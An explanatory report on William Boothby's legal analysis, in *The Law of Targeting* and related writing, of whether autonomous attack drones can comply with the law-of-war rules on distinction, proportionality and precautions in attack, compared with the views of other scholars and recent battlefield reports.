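# William H. Boothby's "The Law of Targeting" on autonomous attack decisions

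## The book and the rules an attacker must follow

*The Law of Targeting* (2012) is a legal treatise by William H. Boothby, a retired British Royal Air Force lawyer, on whom and what the parties to a war may attack. Most of it concerns decisions that people make, such as a planner's choice of bomb or a pilot's decision to fire on a convoy. Section 14.6 (pages 282 to 287) is about uncrewed aircraft that fire their weapons autonomously. The main rules on attacks are older than such aircraft, and Boothby considers whether an attacker who uses one can still comply with them.

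Boothby left the air force in July 2011 as an air commodore and Deputy Director of its legal services. His earlier book, *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2009), was his doctoral thesis, and he served in the expert groups that wrote manuals on the law of air and missile warfare and of cyber warfare. *Bill Boothby on his new book "AI Warfare and the Law"*, his blog post from early 2025, describes how work on the air warfare manual led him to the subject of autonomy. Around 2007 he was drafting a paper on uncrewed aircraft for that group, found that researchers were already working on autonomous versions, and added them to the paper. His fellow experts received the addition with "a modicum of bemusement".

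### The book and the article

The publisher describes *The Law of Targeting* as a comprehensive statement of the law, for people involved in targeting as well as for those who study it. Its twenty-six chapters fall into eight parts:

- Part I: the history and sources of the law, and the kinds of conflict it covers
- Part II: the general principles
- Part III: special protections, for instance of cultural property and the environment
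- Part IV: weapons and particular technologies
- Part V: war at sea, in the air, in outer space and through computer networks
- Part VI: practical matters such as fighting in built-up areas, civil wars and insurgencies
- Part VII: how states put the law into practice, and challenges to it
- Part VIII: whether the law is adequate and has a future

The rules that matter most for autonomous attack are in Part II. Chapter 5 gives the customary rules, which bind all states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Chapter 6 covers distinction and proportionality under the main treaty, chapter 7 the precautions an attacker must take, and chapter 9 the disputed question of how much care a bombing campaign requires. Chapter 14 covers uncrewed aircraft. Its section on firing weapons from them in general starts on page 281 and ends by page 282, while the section on firing autonomously runs for about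 five pages. The difference in length is weak evidence, but it fits Boothby's view elsewhere that attacks by remote pilots are the easy case.

Boothby set out that view the same year in *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that examines remotely piloted aircraft, autonomous attack and cyber attack in turn. The article, which anyone can read in full, refers readers to the book for the customary law, but the wording of one can't be assumed to match the other's. The book places autonomous attack within the law of targeting as a whole. The step-by-step reasoning about autonomous attack below comes from the article, except where the book is named.

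### What makes an attack autonomous

Boothby defines autonomy by how a weapon's target is selected, setting aside the word's use for navigation. An attack is autonomous if a machine selects the target and decides to strike without a human supervising that decision. An aircraft that flies itself to an area and waits there for an operator to pick a target is therefore not making an autonomous attack. If an operator steers the aircraft there by hand, but its software then finds a tank and fires on it unsupervised, the attack is autonomous.

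This is close to the definitions others have adopted since. Sari (2026) reports that most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 describes a system that, once activated, can do so "without further intervention by an operator". The American definition and Boothby's can differ when an operator watches the machine choose, could stop it, and does nothing. The American definition applies because nobody has intervened, but Boothby's may not, because the operator has arguably supervised the machine.

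In 2012 Boothby described autonomous attack aircraft as a future development, but some of the underlying capability was already decades old. Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range, entered service in 1980, and Sari notes that it searches for and detects threats by itself.

Boothby uses remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American Predator and Reaper, for comparison. The controller may sit thousands of miles from the target, but a person still makes the attack decision. Weizmann, writing on the law that governs armed drones, points out that crews use the operational context and intelligence from various other sources as well as the video feed.

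### The duties in Article 57

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main rules on attacks in wars between states. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

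Article 57 turns these ideas into steps, known as precautions in attack. An attacker must:

1. Take constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects.
2. Verify the target: do everything feasible to check that it is a military objective, that it has no special protection (as a hospital has, for example), and that no other rule of the treaty forbids attacking it.
3. Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid incidental harm to civilians and in any event to minimize it.
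4. Refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
5. Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
6. Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
7. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

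States that never joined the treaty do not escape these duties. Boothby regards the precautions as largely customary law, and so binding on everyone.

The treaty requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose the means and refrain from excessive attacks, but it doesn't say who must cancel an attack. When the United Kingdom joined in January 1998, it stated that it understood the duty to cancel to apply only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces the statement. Such a person is easy to identify in a remotely piloted attack, but there may be none in an autonomous attack once the aircraft is out of contact. It is then unclear who has the duty.

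### What "feasible" means

Two of the seven duties, verifying the target and choosing the means, require only what is "feasible". In another of the British statements, the word means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Under a further statement, commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Hindsight therefore can't be used to judge whether an attacker took proper care. Boothby adopts the British definition of "feasible" throughout the article, even replacing the treaty's word with "practicable or practically possible".

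Boothby concludes in the article that the whole of Article 57 applies to autonomous attacks. Because military considerations count towards what is feasible, an attacker might argue that human precautions are impractical when an autonomous aircraft makes its decision, since nobody is present, and that the law therefore cannot demand them. Boothby rejects this argument, "not least because" other methods of carrying out such attacks would allow the attacker to take the precautions.

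Boothby measures feasibility against everything the attacker could have used, including crewed or remotely piloted aircraft, so the limits of one machine are no excuse. Otherwise an attacker could avoid duties by choosing a less capable weapon. His argument is weaker where no alternative exists, for instance where jamming has cut every radio link and air defenses would shoot down any crewed aircraft. An attacker could then argue with some force that the only choice was between an autonomous attack and no attack. Even then, the treaty's wording supports Boothby. The duty to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm is not qualified by the word "feasible", so an attacker who failed to assess that harm could not rely on the assessment being impractical.

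### Distance and the empty cockpit

Boothby argues that the controller of a remotely piloted aircraft owes every duty that a pilot on board would owe, and that these duties are just as exacting. The text of Article 57 supports this view, since it places the main duties on those who plan or decide on an attack and makes no exception for people who do so from far away.

In a footnote to the article, Boothby leaves open whether having no pilot on board makes the duties harder to perform. The answer would depend on whether a pilot could have seen the target directly, whether seeing it would have improved the decision, and whether enemy action would have distracted the pilot, a problem that a controller in Nevada does not have. People fully bound by the law also make mistakes, which matters when comparing machines with them. Boothby begins the article with press reports of attacks that went wrong,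 including an operation in the Afghan province of Oruzgan in February 2010 that killed as many as 23 civilians. A US military investigation harshly criticized a Nevada-based drone crew and American ground commanders for misidentifying civilians as insurgents.

Boothby does not think distance itself makes an attack unlawful, but he is concerned about how it affects information. Planners and commanders must be able to take the precautions and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. He holds that a technology for remote attack becomes lawful to use only when there is an equal technical ability to supply the information the precautions require. He thinks remotely piloted aircraft have broadly reached that point. Autonomous attack has to reach it in another way, because no controller is looking at the incoming information when the machine decides.

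### Checks before the first attack

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal check, the weapon review, long before any mission. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". This duty falls on the state, whereas Article 57 applies mainly to the people responsible for a particular attack.

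In the article, Boothby treats the aircraft and the missile it carries as parts of one weapon system, so a reviewer must assess both. He adds that a weapon would probably be legally unacceptable if it made it impossible to take the precautions that require judgment. The words "some or all" allow a reviewer to find a system lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. A favorable review therefore does not settle whether a given attack is lawful, and the people who send the aircraft out still have to work through Article 57.

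### Facts and judgments

Boothby thinks some of Article 57's duties would be easier to automate than others. Verifying the target is mainly a factual task, such as establishing whether an object is a tank, and he thinks a machine may be able to do this for certain kinds of military equipment. He calls the duties listed after it evaluative and doubts that technology can mechanize them. They include judging whether the chosen weapon and tactics will minimize civilian harm, and whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A sensor could not detect the answer to either question, and the second requires weighing lives against military gain with no common unit for the two. Boothby looks mainly to people for these judgments, which they may be able to make while planning the mission.

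The duty to cancel an attack involves both fact and judgment. Whether the supposed tank is actually a tractor is a question of fact, but deciding that the expected civilian harm has become excessive takes a new judgment, possibly hours after the planners made theirs. Verifying a target can also require judgment. A tank is military by its nature, but a bridge or a house becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, and someone has to decide whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Boothby limits this difficulty in the article by discussing only inherently military objects that a machine can readily recognize.

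## Checking that the target is military

An object that is military by nature is the easiest target for a machine to check. In the 2012 article, Boothby reasons that engineers can program software to recognize tanks, artillery or armored personnel carriers. If the software distinguishes them adequately from civilian objects, the attacker may be able to satisfy the duty to verify the target, provided the attacker is doing everything feasible. This condition keeps people involved, because planners who know that farmers are harvesting along a certain road, for instance, can't ignore this just because the drone has a good camera.

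Weapons that recognize targets in this way already exist. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot comply with the law. It points to missiles that home in on radio signals and anti-tank weapons that find armored vehicles by radar. Such weapons are most reliable where the target has no civilian counterpart, as with warships. Tanks are harder to identify, since some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of a heavy vehicle, and construction or farm machinery can set them off.

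Boothby warns in a footnote to his article that opposing forces may also make recognition harder by corrupting the image, interfering with sensors or using decoys. A dummy tank only wastes a missile, but interference that makes a tractor hard to distinguish from a tank could lead the weapon to kill a farmer.

### When no other way of attacking exists

According to Boothby, a machine's limits do not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that another method of attack would allow. Suppose a drone's software recognizes armored carriers but cannot make out the red cross on an armored ambulance. A remotely piloted aircraft with a sharper camera could detect the cross, so an attacker who sends the autonomous drone anyway has not done everything feasible to check the target.

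A comparison in Wood's article seems to support the opposite conclusion. Infantry clearing a trench can often see and hear that an enemy soldier is disabled. A pilot or an artillery crew usually can't, and the law does not require them to, because their duty depends on the information reasonably available when they decide. If a pilot's limited view reduces the pilot's duty, a drone's limited sensors might also reduce the duty of whoever launches it.

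But the duty to verify also falls on those who plan an attack, and they choose between the infantry, the pilot and the drone. Boothby holds them responsible for that choice. He can't mean that every conceivable alternative counts, though, because military considerations are part of what is feasible. Nobody thinks a commander must send soldiers into a trench merely because they would see more than a pilot. Presumably the attacker must be able to use the alternative without an unreasonable loss of life or chance of success. How much extra risk an attacker must accept for a better look at the target is a hard question that the word "feasible" doesn't settle.

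If there is no alternative, the duty to verify requires only what the planners and the drone can manage. But Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians the object of attack, and it forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Like the duty to refrain from excessive attacks, these bans apply regardless of what is feasible. An attacker with a poor recognizer may therefore do all the checking the law requires and still have to call off the attack. Wood would allow the attacker more latitude, since he thinks even highly limited systems may be permissible where failure would be a strategic calamity.

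### How accurate is accurate enough

Boothby's test is whether the software distinguishes "adequately". No single accuracy figure can settle that, as an example invented for this report shows. In the example, a recognizer detects 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. The drone fires once at everything the recognizer labels a tank.

| Tanks in the area | Civilian trucks in the area | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected strikes on trucks | Share of strikes that are wrong |
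|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 20 | 200 | 19.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 19.8 | 20 | 50% |

The recognizer is the same in every row, and only the traffic differs. The rate at which it mistakes trucks for tanks would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand to keep wrong strikes at 1% among 2,000 trucks. The table assumes that the drone looks at each truck once. If it looked ten times and its errors were independent, it would fire on nearly one truck in ten. Real errors are more likely to cluster, so that one model of farm vehicle triggers the software almost every time and others never do.

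A commander therefore can't judge from a test report alone whether the recognizer is good enough for a particular road. Somebody also has to know what traffic uses the road, and that information has to come from people or earlier surveillance.

The law sets no numerical threshold for how certain an attacker must be that a target is military. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, explains that lawyers measure targeting decisions against what a reasonable commander would do in good faith with the information available, whereas software needs its parameters in advance. Vestner expects the standard to drift towards statistical certainty at preset levels of probability, for human decisions as well as automated ones. This would at least force states to acknowledge to themselves how much error they accept, but they could end up applying a threshold chosen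 for an empty desert to a drone over a busy highway.

Boothby has since come to think that numbers may be necessary. In a post for the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, which testers could apply in weapon reviews. He also wants tests to reproduce the kind, sources and quantity of data that a system will receive in operations. For a tank recognizer, the test data should include a realistic number of trucks.

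### People as targets

In the 2012 article Boothby rules out autonomous attacks on people "for the time being". A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a person's protection can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to defend himself becomes *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. If a machine recognizes a human figure, even one with a rifle, that does not establish whether the person is protected.

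The words "for the time being" tie the exclusion to the state of technology. The question would reopen if autonomous systems could reliably tell combatants from civilians and could also tell combatants who can still fight from those who are *hors de combat*.

Wood thinks machines can already do much of this in wars between uniformed armies. Software can match clothing to an enemy uniform. Surrender is also easier to recognize than critics suppose, because the treaty protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker doesn't have to guess at hidden intentions. Software can recognize people who lay down their weapons and raise their hands. This is a good answer to the claim that machines would need to read minds, but it is less complete in practice, since soldiers may also surrender by calling out, and a drone overhead may not hear them.

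Wounded soldiers are harder to classify, because an injured soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. Software that detects blood or a missing limb would therefore not be enough. Vestner reports that lawyers generally use common sense and good faith to decide whether someone counts as wounded. A more observable version of the test requires that the person need medical assistance and commit no hostile act. Vestner expects that states using AI will either disregard a wounded soldier's intentions or infer them from behavior. Either approach would simplify the test, which is partly why a machine would pass it.

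Civilians who join the fighting are the most difficult group. Still-controversial guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross requires that their act reach a threshold of harm, cause the harm directly, and have a "belligerent nexus", meaning roughly that the person acts to support one side against the other. Vestner considers the first two observable but the third hard to establish, because it depends on perceived intent. For example, a shopkeeper firing at looters may look just like a fighter.

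Wood's cautious solution is for software to treat everyone without a uniform as a civilian until they use a weapon against soldiers or protected people. The software would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone, although these may be lawful targets. The law permits an attacker to miss lawful targets, so this seems acceptable. But the shopkeeper is still in danger unless the software can also work out whom he is shooting at and why.

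### Autonomous attacks by 2026

Armies are already using and developing targeting software while these legal questions remain unsettled. Most of the software in Vestner's account assists people. The American Project Maven detects, classifies and tracks objects in video, and a pod on the French Rafale fighter recognizes targets automatically. Toggweiler's *Ukraine: Russische Soldaten von autonomen KI-Drohnen getötet* reports that a Ukrainian unit went further, using autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a truck in what was described as a test two years earlier.

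On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined debris from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on *The New York Times*. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

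The investigators work for one side in the war. If they are right, the attack went beyond the limits of Boothby's 2012 argument, even though its apparent target was an object. A gas station is not military by nature, so it becomes a military objective only if, for example, the army is refueling there and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A camera and a cheap computer can find a gas station, but they can't determine from its shape whether either condition is met.

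In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. In his 2026 post, Boothby similarly expects states whose survival is at stake to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage, even where some readings of the law would prohibit it.

### Doubt and explanation

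Boothby's later work breaks each rule into the abilities a system would need in order to comply with it. His slides on the 2025 book, *AI Warfare and the Law*, put several of these as questions:

- Will the system distinguish combatants, civilians and people who are *hors de combat*?
- Does it recognize doubt, and will it apply the rule on doubt?
- Will it reliably identify objects that are military by nature, and has testing checked this?
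- Is its reasoning transparent?

The slides also discuss objects that are military because of their location or purpose. For location, a system would have to assess the operational context, and Boothby suggests that a human briefing before the mission might help. For purpose, it would have to assess how the enemy intends to use the object later.

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. A separate rule covers doubt about objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Boothby is right to separate recognizing doubt from applying the rule. Software may put the probability that a figure is a combatant at only 60%, which is a kind of recognition, but the drone may still fire because somebody set the threshold at 55%.

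Recognition is also harder than it sounds. In the invented example, half of the vehicles that the software identifies as tanks among 2,000 trucks are really trucks, so there is serious doubt about every identification. The software may still report high confidence each time, because its score reflects its training images rather than the traffic on this road. To handle doubt properly, a system would need information about its surroundings as well as a clear picture of the target.

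In his 2026 post, Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how the system reached them. The system may have been right for the wrong reasons and could apply the same logic disastrously later. He concedes that people also make mistakes, but others can usually identify a human error and learn from it. He also wants testers to establish whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it malfunctions. In an autonomous attack there may be no operator to alert, so the system would have to hold its fire instead.

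### Weapons and the ways people use them

Critics object that machines cannot make these distinctions at all, and many want a ban. Human Rights Watch, for example, has argued that autonomous weapons would have great and perhaps insurmountable difficulty telling lawful from unlawful targets. When states met for UN talks in November 2026, they left open whether any future rules will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

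Wood replies that the principle of distinction governs how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. A bomb can't tell civilians from combatants, yet an army may lawfully drop one on an isolated ammunition depot. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes excavators for tanks likewise poses no problem where there are no excavators. Where there are excavators, the commander has to consider the risk to civilians and whether a more discriminating weapon is available.

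Schmitt (2013) made an earlier, more careful version of this point against Human Rights Watch, separating weapons that the law prohibits as such from unlawful uses of otherwise lawful weapons. The first category matters because Article 51 does cover weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A recognizer that performed no better than chance would be hard to justify under that rule anywhere near civilians. Wood's argument refutes the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, but each system still has to be shown to fall outside Schmitt's first category.

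Wood tests the argument on a military headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander must use the drone, because it is expected to kill fewer civilians. Shooting a cleaner by mistake may seem worse than killing her with a bomb aimed at the building, but Wood answers that the commander attacks the headquarters in both cases, since the drone is not an agent and only executes a process.

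The answer works because a person has already chosen the headquarters. It is much weaker for a drone that patrols a district looking for something to attack, which is closer to what Boothby means by autonomous attack. In that case the commander has not picked a specific military objective, and the cleaner may be the only thing that anyone or anything has aimed at. Boothby raises the same difficulty in his slides when he asks what the "object of attack" was if the system is a black box. Wood accepts that a drone without limits on where and how long it operates could pose grave risks. Tight limits make the patrol more like the headquarters case, but they also give much of the choice of target back to the people who set them.

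## Judging the expected harm to civilians

Limits on where and how long a drone may search also matter for the precautions that require judgment, such as minimizing civilian harm and weighing it against military advantage. In the 2012 article, Boothby proposes that people make these judgments before the aircraft takes off.

### Why judgments are harder to automate

Engineers can test a tank recognizer on thousands of pictures and count its mistakes because people agree on which pictures show tanks. There is no agreed set of correct answers for "excessive" harm, a term the treaty doesn't define. A 2000 report for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016), pointed out how hard it is to weigh innocent lives against capturing a particular objective. The report suggested the reasonable-commander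 standard because commanders differ in doctrine and combat experience.

Lawyers also disagree about what the rule means. According to the Red Cross commentary on the treaty, civilian losses should never be extensive. The *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare, which Boothby helped write, says that extensive harm may be lawful if the advantage is great enough, and that slight harm may be unlawful if the advantage is negligible. A programmer would have to pick one of these readings before writing any code.

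Computers already help to estimate the harm, though. Vestner describes a common method that uses past observations, probability calculations and modeling to estimate how many civilians may be hurt or killed. The commander then decides whether that number is acceptable. Software can therefore help to predict harm if it has good data, and Boothby's doubts apply most strongly to letting it decide whether the military gain justifies the harm. Even there he seems to leave the question open, since in a footnote to the article he refers readers to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's technical proposals for overcoming such problems.

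### Judging the harm before launch

Boothby reasons that planners can sometimes make the judgment for the machine. They may have pattern-of-life data, meaning observations of when and where civilians are usually present. They also know the area and period of the search, the weapons on board, and roughly how much it is worth to destroy the kind of target they are looking for. If they can conclude from this that no strike the aircraft might make would cause excessive harm, they may send it. This may be possible over deserts, steppe and remote seas. Where planners can't predict the harm, as in a crowded city, launching the aircraft would breach Article 57, because nobody would have made the judgment it requires.

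The book takes a similar approach, judging by the passages that Saxon cites. The planner specifies the area or the objective, the munitions, the recognition technology and how good the recognition has to be. In a "relatively depopulated area" or an "exclusively military area", precautions taken during planning may be enough for the whole mission. At a UN meeting of experts in 2015, Boothby described the test more strictly, saying that a person must be able to determine that the programmed attacks will always comply "in all foreseeable circumstances".

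That is a demanding standard, but planners can make it easier to meet. A smaller warhead kills people over a smaller area, and a shorter search gives civilians less time to arrive. Better surveillance also helps, although a week of it can miss seasonal movements, such as herders bringing their animals through a valley every October.

### A desert and a city

The expected harm to civilians depends heavily on where a weapon is used. As an invented example, suppose a weapon kills everyone within 0.01 square kilometers, a square 100 meters on each side. If civilians are spread at random, the expected number of civilian deaths per strike is this area multiplied by the number of civilians per square kilometer.

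In a desert with 0.01 civilians per square kilometer, a strike is expected to kill 0.0001 civilians, or one in every 10,000 strikes. In a city with 5,000 civilians per square kilometer, the same weapon is expected to kill 50 per strike, half a million times as many.

The desert case is easy to judge, since destroying almost any working enemy tank justifies a one-in-10,000 chance of a civilian death. An average of 50 civilian deaths for one tank would be excessive on almost any view, but a single strike might kill nobody in a closed-off street at night or several hundred people in a market at noon. So even if the target were valuable enough to justify a few deaths, the planners could not tell whether a particular strike would stay within that limit.

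### When refugees enter the desert

Suppose the desert search area covers 10,000 square kilometers and about 100 civilians live there. After launch, 2,000 refugees enter it on foot in a column two kilometers long, or one person per meter.

| Situation | Expected civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|
| Desert as the planners assumed it | 0.0001 |
| Refugees present, tanks equally likely to be anywhere | 0.0021 |
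| Refugees and tanks all on the same 100-kilometer track | 2 |
| Tank in the middle of the column | 100 |

The planners assumed that the number of civilians would stay the same, but it has changed. Correcting that number alone makes little difference, because 2,100 people in such a large desert are still very few per square kilometer. The more dangerous mistake is assuming that the locations of civilians and tanks are unrelated. Refugees and armies both need passable tracks, bridges and water. If they share one track, the expected toll is 20,000 times what the planners calculated, and if a tank is driving through the column of refugees, a strike on the tank is twice as deadly as the average strike in the city.

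Planners therefore need to know who could reach the area during the search as well as who is there at the start. The Israeli Harpy NG, a munition that circles until it finds an enemy radar, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a description quoted in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). In that time, people walking at four kilometers an hour could cover 36 kilometers, and people in trucks could cover several hundred. If the area is empty at launch, planners have little basis for expecting it to be empty nine hours later unless the surroundings are empty too.

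### The duty to cancel or suspend

The launch may have been lawful on the information the planners had, but the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive. The British military manual, which Boothby cites in a footnote, places this duty on those carrying out the orders. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft would see the refugees and hold their fire, but an autonomous aircraft may have no crew watching.

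An attacker could argue that nothing has "become apparent" if no person or sensor has detected the column. This reading fits the words of the treaty, but it would give attackers a reason to use aircraft that detect less. Boothby's argument about feasibility also counts against it, because the attacker could have sent an aircraft with a crew watching.

His planning solution can satisfy the duty to cancel only if the planners can be sure before launch that no reason to cancel will arise. In the example, that depends on whether they could have foreseen the refugees. If there was fighting in the next valley, the planners should have expected people to flee and should not have launched. If nobody could have foreseen the refugees, the planners may have complied with the law even though the strike killed a hundred of them. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has a reason to want supervision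 during the flight as well.

Jensen is more permissive than Boothby about machine judgment but stricter about the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. He holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to do so, whether the evidence comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors. He recognizes that some weapons, such as artillery shells, cannot be recalled once fired. The same can be true of cruise missiles. Saxon recounts that President Clinton was aghast to learn that missiles he had sent against Iraq's intelligence headquarters had no cameras and could not turn back.

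Someone had already chosen the headquarters as the target when the cruise missiles were launched, but a drone that is still searching has not yet found its target, and a radio order or a check in its software could still prevent the strike. The exception for shells and missiles should therefore cover only the munition that the drone releases, not the hours of searching beforehand.

### The attack as a whole

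When the United Kingdom joined Additional Protocol I, it declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack considered as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. Boothby relies on this statement. He also quotes the lawyer Stefan Oeter, who argues that modern operations combine many separate actions and that looking at each one alone would hide their purpose.

The advantage is easier to judge before launch when it is assessed for the mission as a whole. Destroying one tank may achieve little by itself, but destroying most of an armored reserve on the night before an offensive could decide the battle. The planners know about the offensive, which a drone's sensors can't detect, so they can estimate what the whole mission is worth without knowing which tanks the drone will find.

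An attacker who counts the military gain from the whole offensive must also count the expected civilian deaths from the whole offensive. Forty strikes would be expected to cause a total of 0.004 deaths in the empty desert, but 80 along the shared track. Comparing the total gain with the deaths from each strike separately could justify an offensive that causes excessive civilian harm.

The military advantage can also disappear during the flight. If headquarters calls off the offensive, destroying the tanks may no longer justify any civilian deaths, even though nothing in the desert has changed. No sensor on the drone could detect the cancellation, so the drone would need a radio link or a search short enough for the plan to remain valid.

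Boothby's method also assumes that planners may approve a class of targets, such as any enemy tank in the area. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report that some lawyers interpret the treaty's phrase "specific military objective" as allowing a class of targets, while others insist on one specific target for autonomous weapons. On the narrower reading, an autonomous search for tanks would be unlawful even in a desert with no civilians.

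### Consequences for weapon review

Boothby thinks a weapon that made the evaluative precautions impossible would probably fail its review, but that a drone need not weigh civilian harm itself to pass, because planners can make that judgment. The planners must be able to restrict the drone's area, duration, targets and munitions, and the drone must reliably stay within those limits. If jamming could make it drift from the desert over a town, they could not rely on their estimate of civilian harm.

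Jensen would also have reviewers test the ability to cancel an attack, and review a system again if it adapts or learns on the battlefield. Saxon wants reviewers to insist on designs that leave proportionality and other complex value judgments to people. Under Saxon's standard, a drone might be unacceptable even if its planners could predict the harm perfectly.

### Whether a person has to judge each attack

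In *Defending the Boundary*, a Geneva Academy briefing, Brehm (2017) calls for active and constant human control over every individual attack. Under her proposal, the control may be continuous or "at least frequent, periodic", and people must limit each attack in space and time so that they can notice changes and respond. Boothby instead uses similar limits to make the harm so predictable that people can stop watching. An hourly check might have saved the refugees, but it requires a working radio link, and Brehm notes that armies want autonomous weapons partly to fight where communications fail.

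Brehm's demands go beyond the text of Article 57. They are meant to safeguard human dignity and human rights, and Brehm acknowledges that no rule of international law specifically restricted autonomy in weapons at the time. The demands are best read as an argument about what people must do to remain in control, and a state could accept or reject that argument without misreading the treaty.

Saxon criticizes Boothby's solution, arguing that war is so unpredictable that planning only brings the weapon "to the entrance of the battlespace", after which the software has to handle whatever nobody foresaw, such as the refugee column. He accepts, however, that planning may be enough in the depopulated or exclusively military areas that Boothby describes, so on this point they differ mainly about how many other places could qualify.

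Saxon's other objection would remain even if prediction were perfect. He regards reasoning about difficult values as central to human identity, and thinks handing it to machines damages human dignity even if they do it well. He would still let them gather data and calculate expected damage. This objection is stronger against a machine that weighs lives itself than against Boothby's proposal, in which the planners have already done the weighing. It applies to his proposal only where the software has to fill gaps the planners left.

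Jensen disagrees, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, and that the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if a machine achieves it. He points out that states have not agreed on how much human control the law requires. In 2019 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually.

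Jensen also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing and the aircraft's computer, and does no legal analysis during the flight. A targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed the target. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the attack. But people still made that judgment, so the example supports Boothby's approach better than it supports leaving people out of the judgment.

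Bruun and colleagues, who drew on states' proposals and a workshop with 27 legal experts, found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to support and carry out parts of these judgments. They also found wide agreement that this use has limits, partly because some rules are addressed to humans and some judgments depend too much on context. Boothby's solution depends on how far in advance people can fulfill their duties, and states still disagree about that.

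Boothby's position lies between these views. Like Jensen, he finds no rule that bans autonomous attack as such, and his doubts about machine judgment concern technology, which has improved greatly since 2012. Like Brehm and Saxon, he relies on people to make the judgment in practice, but he would let them finish it before launch if the surroundings are predictable enough. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, similarly concludes in a 2018 chapter that the precautions raise valid concerns but that autonomous weapons will probably be lawful in many circumstances.

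### Putting numbers into the rules

Software that made these judgments itself would need fixed parameters, as it does for recognizing targets, even though the law leaves terms such as "excessive" open. Vestner describes an existing computer model of proportionality that assigns weights to military advantage and to civilian lives and property, adds probabilities, and compares the totals. Someone still has to choose the weights, for example by deciding how many civilian lives a tank is worth. Vestner notes that states may prefer not to agree on such numbers, because vague rules leave them more freedom.

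Using numbers could also distort the duty to take feasible precautions. Vestner imagines an army that treats a precaution as not feasible if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicts with military needs. A program that tested ten independent precautions one by one, each with a 15% chance, would reject them all, even though together they would prevent the harm about 80% of the time.

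Vestner cites a 2013 chapter by Boothby alongside Human Rights Watch for the view that nobody can quantify the targeting rules, so people must always make the decisions. This makes Boothby sound stricter than he is in the article, where he allows people to decide in advance. His planners could use a number without assigning a general value to a life, for instance by forbidding the drone to fire if it detects more than one person besides the crew near a tank. The drone would then only have to count people, which is closer to recognition than to judgment.

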